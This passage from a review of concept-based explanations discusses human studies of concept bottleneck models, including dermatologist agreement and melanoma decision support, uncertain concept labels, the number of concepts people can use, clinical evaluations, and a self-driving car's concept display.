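Basu and colleagues describe the 33,732 concepts as medical, although Atlas drew them from general text. They chose which concepts to change based on activations, not names. Their result is evidence against the idea that adjusting whichever concepts correlate with success can repair a weak model. It does not show whether a concept called "drug interaction" responds to drug interactions. Testing that would require pharmacists to label passages that the annotator model has not seen.

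## Studies with people and systems in use

Asking experts to check a model's concepts works only if the experts broadly agree with one another. Most of the knee findings were rated by only one reader, so their labels can't be used to measure how much radiologists agree on them. Agreement on skin lesions has been measured directly, and it was low.

### How far dermatologists agree

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, showed clinicians magnified photographs of melanomas and harmless moles (nevi). The clinicians diagnosed each lesion and justified their diagnosis by choosing features from a fixed list. The list includes "grey patterns" for melanoma and "only one pattern and only one colour" for nevi.

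The researchers measured the overlap between two clinicians' lists of features by doubling the number of features both had chosen and dividing by the total length of the two lists. If one clinician picks three features and another picks two, with one in common, the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4. Over 5,165 pairs of clinicians looking at the same image, the average overlap was 0.28 and the median was close to zero, so about half of the pairs had almost no features in common.

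Some of this low overlap reflects disagreement about the diagnosis, since the list has separate features for melanomas and nevi. Without help, the clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on nevi) was only 66.2%. If 30% of the pairs disagreed on the diagnosis and shared no features, the overlap among the rest would be 0.28/0.7 = 0.4, which is still low for people who made the same diagnosis from the same image.

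For the training labels, 14 board-certified dermatologists annotated 3,611 images. They already knew the correct diagnosis, and their task was to explain it. A dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma will look for signs of melanoma, so the labels probably reflect the diagnosis as well as the appearance of the skin. At least two people annotated each lesion, and a feature counted as present if any of them chose it.

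One annotator labelled most of the nevi "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that resembles a melanoma. This became the classifier's most common explanation for a nevus, and many of the clinicians in the study did not accept it. The classifier had learned its labels well enough, but this label reflected one annotator's habit.

The average overlap between the classifier's features and the clinicians' was 0.27, almost the same as between two clinicians. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment, though a more cautious reading is that the overlap was low in both cases.

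### What "probably" means to a model

People can also be unsure of their own labels. The original CUB annotators marked each answer as a guess, probable or definite. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when someone corrects a concept score with a probability instead of a yes or no.

The first difficulty is turning "probably" into a number. Suppose an annotator says that a bird's bill is probably dagger-shaped, and the list has nine bill shapes. If "probably" means 0.7, one could enter 0.7 for dagger-shaped and 0.3 for each of the other eight. These values add up to 3.1, but they should add up to 1 because the bill has only one of the shapes. The annotator may instead have been hesitating between two shapes and certain that the other seven were wrong. Collins and colleagues found that the choice of number and the way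 the doubt was spread could both greatly change how well corrections worked.

They therefore collected more detailed answers from 89 people recruited online. Each person labelled two bird photographs for all 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour and tail shape. For each group, they selected the options they thought plausible and dragged a bar to set the probability of each. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 answers.

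Most annotators were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that an option they rated at 70% was correct roughly 70% of the time. Part of this came from easy cases, such as giving purple a probability of zero. The annotators gave too little probability to unlikely options and too much to likely ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues judged correctness against the average label for the species, which they say is not definitive. For example, an honest "I can't tell" counted as an error when the bird's tail was out of view.

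When the researchers used these answers to correct concept embedding models, some corrections changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, and others changed a right prediction to a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels reduced the damage but did not remove it. The test was harder than ordinary use because the models had already misclassified about half of the photographs. In simulations with chest x-rays and handwritten digits, training with some uncertainty also made corrections more robust, but too much uncertainty made the models worse. The latent-class models that treat each correction as fallible evidence are a later response to the same problem.

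### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked how many concepts a person can handle at once. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, most with little knowledge of machine learning, and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw photographs of scenes with a list of concepts, which had 8, 16 or 32 entries depending on the group, and ticked the ones they could see. As they ticked, the screen updated the scores of four scene types. The fourth group saw ten example pictures for each type instead. Everyone then said which type they thought the model would predict.

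| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | | 60.0% |

In the first three rows, the last column shows how often the concepts people ticked gave the model's actual prediction the highest score. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The example pictures did nearly as well as the concepts and took less time. With about 30 people in each group and wide variation between people, a gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

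Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the dataset's own concept labels led to the model's prediction, so someone who ticked exactly those concepts would have scored 100%. Participants' actual scores were around 64%, so replacing the dataset's labels with ordinary people's labels lost more than a third of the correct answers. Simulated corrections leave out this loss because they use the dataset's labels.

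When people could choose between shorter explanations and more accurate ones, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers therefore recommend staying below 32. That exact limit is based on preference, since recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts and nobody had to label more than 32. Still, the 112 attributes of the standard bird models are far more than most people would want to read.

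They also compared how hard concepts and classes are for a model to learn. They trained linear classifiers on features from a standard image network and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for classes on the scenes, and 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for classes on the CUB birds. One explanation of "bathroom" used the toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom.

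Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising a toilet if toilets are harder to learn than bathrooms. This is a fair objection to explanations fitted to a finished network, but it applies less directly to a bottleneck model, which has to predict the toilet before the bathroom. If the model predicts toilets poorly, however, training strongly favours encoding other information in the toilet score to help predict the bathroom.

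### What people do when they can change the scores

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recorded how experts and lay people changed concepts. The experts' changes were almost evenly split between correcting errors and adjusting features to see how the prediction responded. Among lay participants with accurate models, nearly 75% of changes were of the second kind. Most simulations assume that users change a concept only to correct an error.

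Participants also experimented by changing the concept scores. This helps people learn how the model weighs its concepts, and the paper cites it as support for the claim that bottleneck models are more interpretable. However, the paper notes that users have to find these explanations themselves by repeated probing, which may be impractical in many settings. Participants made fewer changes as the study went on, but lay people still made more changes when a concept was wrong, so boredom probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

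It is harder to establish whether any of this improves decisions. A study needs at least four conditions to separate the possible causes: no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with concepts, and the answer with concepts that people can change. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* points out that earlier studies lacked some of these. In one, concept explanations improved people's performance at two game-like tasks, but participants could not change the concepts. The researchers also measured performance afterwards, without help, so the study tested training more than decision support. In another, changing concepts seemed to help lay users, especially when the model was relatively inaccurate. But every participant could change the concepts, so the benefit might have come from the model's answer alone.

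### Melanoma diagnosis with and without explanations

The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues included three of the four conditions. Its classifier predicts features from the dermatologists' list, then predicts melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. Because the designers wrote this rule, the class layer could not learn to exploit small differences in the feature scores. The dermatologists also outlined each feature, and the training penalised the network for attending outside those outlines. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network of the same type.

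In the study, 116 participants completed every phase, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. They first diagnosed 15 images alone, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis plus the features it had found and their locations. At least two weeks separated the phases.

| Support | Balanced accuracy | Agreement with the classifier | Agreement when the classifier was wrong |
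|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | | |
| Diagnosis | 72.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 79.5% | 67.9% |

The classifier's diagnosis alone improved clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding an explanation improved it by less than one more point, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Clinicians followed the classifier slightly but significantly more often when it gave an explanation. They also followed its mistakes 4.8 points more often, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.2 to 10.9. The study therefore cannot rule out that explanations made clinicians considerably more likely to follow wrong advice.

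Chanda and colleagues report that clinicians' confidence in their own diagnosis rose significantly, by 12.25%, and their trust in the classifier by 17.52%, compared with seeing the classifier's diagnosis alone. The average ratings in the paper imply smaller changes, from about 7.5 to 7.8 on a ten-point scale for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. The percentages probably come from averaging the relative change in each rating, which gives extra weight to increases from a low starting point. For example, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100%, but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50%.

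Some of the extra confidence may have come from familiarity with the lesions. Explanations always came last, when almost all the clinicians were seeing the same lesions for the third time, and no group received the plain diagnosis twice for comparison.

Clinicians trusted the classifier much more when it agreed with their diagnosis, with trust averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they did not. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was slightly higher if the classifier had also picked similar features to the clinician (a correlation of 0.23). But trust was practically the same when the classifier reported strong evidence (6.95) as when it reported weak evidence (6.96). If clinicians had been using the explanations to judge when to rely on the classifier, weak evidence should have lowered their trust.

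A follow-up found a small improvement in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images each, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), equivalent to less than half an image per dermatologist. It rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Among the 25 who took part on site, the increase from 84.0% to 86.3% was not significant, though an effect of this size could easily go undetected in a group that small.

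The researchers suggest that the result was better because the new classifier was more accurate, it displayed only its most confident explanation, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. Explanations again always came second. All the lesions had been suspicious enough for a biopsy and half were melanomas, so the results may not apply in a clinic where most moles are clearly harmless.

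When the dermatologists disagreed with the classifier, their eyes paused on more points. Without explanations, they averaged 19.6 pauses when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. They evidently examined disputed cases more closely, and explanations did not reduce the effort. For cases in which the classifier was wrong, there was no significant difference between the two kinds of support.

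The first classifier derived its diagnosis from the features. The second predicts the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs of the same network, so that it can also use images without feature labels. As a result, its explanation does not determine its diagnosis. The study that found better decisions used this second classifier, in which the diagnosis depends less on the concepts. An explanation can evidently help a dermatologist by pointing to something worth looking at, even if the classifier did not reach its diagnosis that way.

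### Evidence from clinics

Few concept-based systems have documented results from everyday clinical work. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers six evaluations of concept-based explanations. In the largest prospective evaluation, 46 participants in six hospitals judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. These explanations were based on anatomical landmarks and image quality. Of the six, this evaluation is the closest to evidence from practice, but its usefulness ratings do not show that patients received better diagnoses.

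The review also compares three small studies of prostate MRI. Ten radiologists gave poor ratings to maps of influential pixels, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In a companion study, such maps did not help ten participants detect lesions. Seven radiologists who used interactive concept explanations reported better understanding and trust and scored lesions more accurately. The review concludes that the type of explanation matters for clinical use. That may be right, but the studies also differed in design, and seven people are too few to confirm it.

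Much of the other medical work uses only simulated corrections. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) mentions two ultrasound models that accept corrections, one for appendicitis in children and one for breast lesions. In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, Bunnell (2024) found that correcting every feature lowered the AUC for cancer from 0.863 to 0.839, while a more limited correction raised it to 0.885. For breast and lung images, *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) reports AUC gains of 0.011 to 0.139 from replacing only the wrong scores. This assumes the radiologist already knows which scores are wrong, and the paper leaves trials with radiologists to future work.

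### A self-driving car that displays its concepts

The most detailed field test comes from outside medicine. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a joint project of MIT and the self-driving car company Motional. *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

A self-driving car's planner determines how the car moves next. CW-Net translates the internal activity of a neural-network planner into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", which a display shows to the driver. According to Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, the final stage of the decision depends only on these concepts. This makes CW-Net a bottleneck, unlike a system that generates a plausible explanation after the car has acted. Tomov, a researcher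 at Motional, reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of that of leading planners.

As with bottlenecks for images, neither this design nor good driving shows that the names of the concepts are accurate.

The researchers installed CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver. In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display had indicated that the cause was a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none.

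In the second case, the car detected a cyclist and stopped, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. The driver became more cautious, and later analysis showed that this was justified, because a separate safety system had applied the brakes. Tomov's statement that a concept triggers the braking whenever the car brakes is therefore true of the planner, but not of the safety system, which can brake without any concept being involved.

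Zewe (2026), in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, says the tests took place on a private track, while Tomov says they also took place on public roads around Las Vegas. The planner was an early experimental version with known gaps, so the explanations may have had more faults to reveal than they would with a finished product.

Zewe reports that the explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour more accurately, and that a larger simulation study with non-experts had similar results. Neither Zewe nor Tomov says how large the improvement was. The cone test shows that the display can correct a misconception, but someone who no longer blames the cone may still not be able to predict where the car will stop next.

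### Whether a useful explanation shows matching meaning

In the cone test, the display was useful even though it read "approaching stopped vehicle" when there was no stopped vehicle on the road. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its past training data. If so, the score was named correctly, and the planner misrepresented the road. But the score might instead have responded to something about that stretch of road, such as a layout where cars in the training data often stopped. In that case the name was wrong, though the driver would still have been right to stop blaming the cone. Parking a real car in various places, and driving past similar layouts without one, would help distinguish these explanations.

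A score can also help an expert even when it depends on the wrong evidence. Suppose 50 knees in a collection have a faint bone spur, and a radiologist working alone finds 35 of them. A "spur" score responds to a marker that the hospital prints on certain films, and it happens to flag 12 of the 15 knees she missed. She looks at those films again and sees the spurs, which brings her total to 47. A reader study would show a large improvement, but the improvement would disappear at a hospital that does not print the marker.

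Such a score is safe only if she checks it. If she accepts a flag because "bone spur" is a sensible reason to suspect arthritis, its plausibility makes her more likely to miss an error. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* similarly warns that heatmaps can look clinically sensible without reflecting how the model decided.

Asking people to predict what a system will do is a better test than asking whether they trust it, because a misleading explanation should produce wrong predictions. But a driver who spends a week with the car may notice that "approaching stopped vehicle" comes on at a particular bend, and learn to predict the car's behaviour well while ignoring what the words mean. The driver has then adapted to a badly named score, much as a trained class layer does. To test the name itself, researchers would need people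 who have never used the system to predict its behaviour from the displayed concept alone, in situations where the named feature is present without the features that usually accompany it, or they are present without it.
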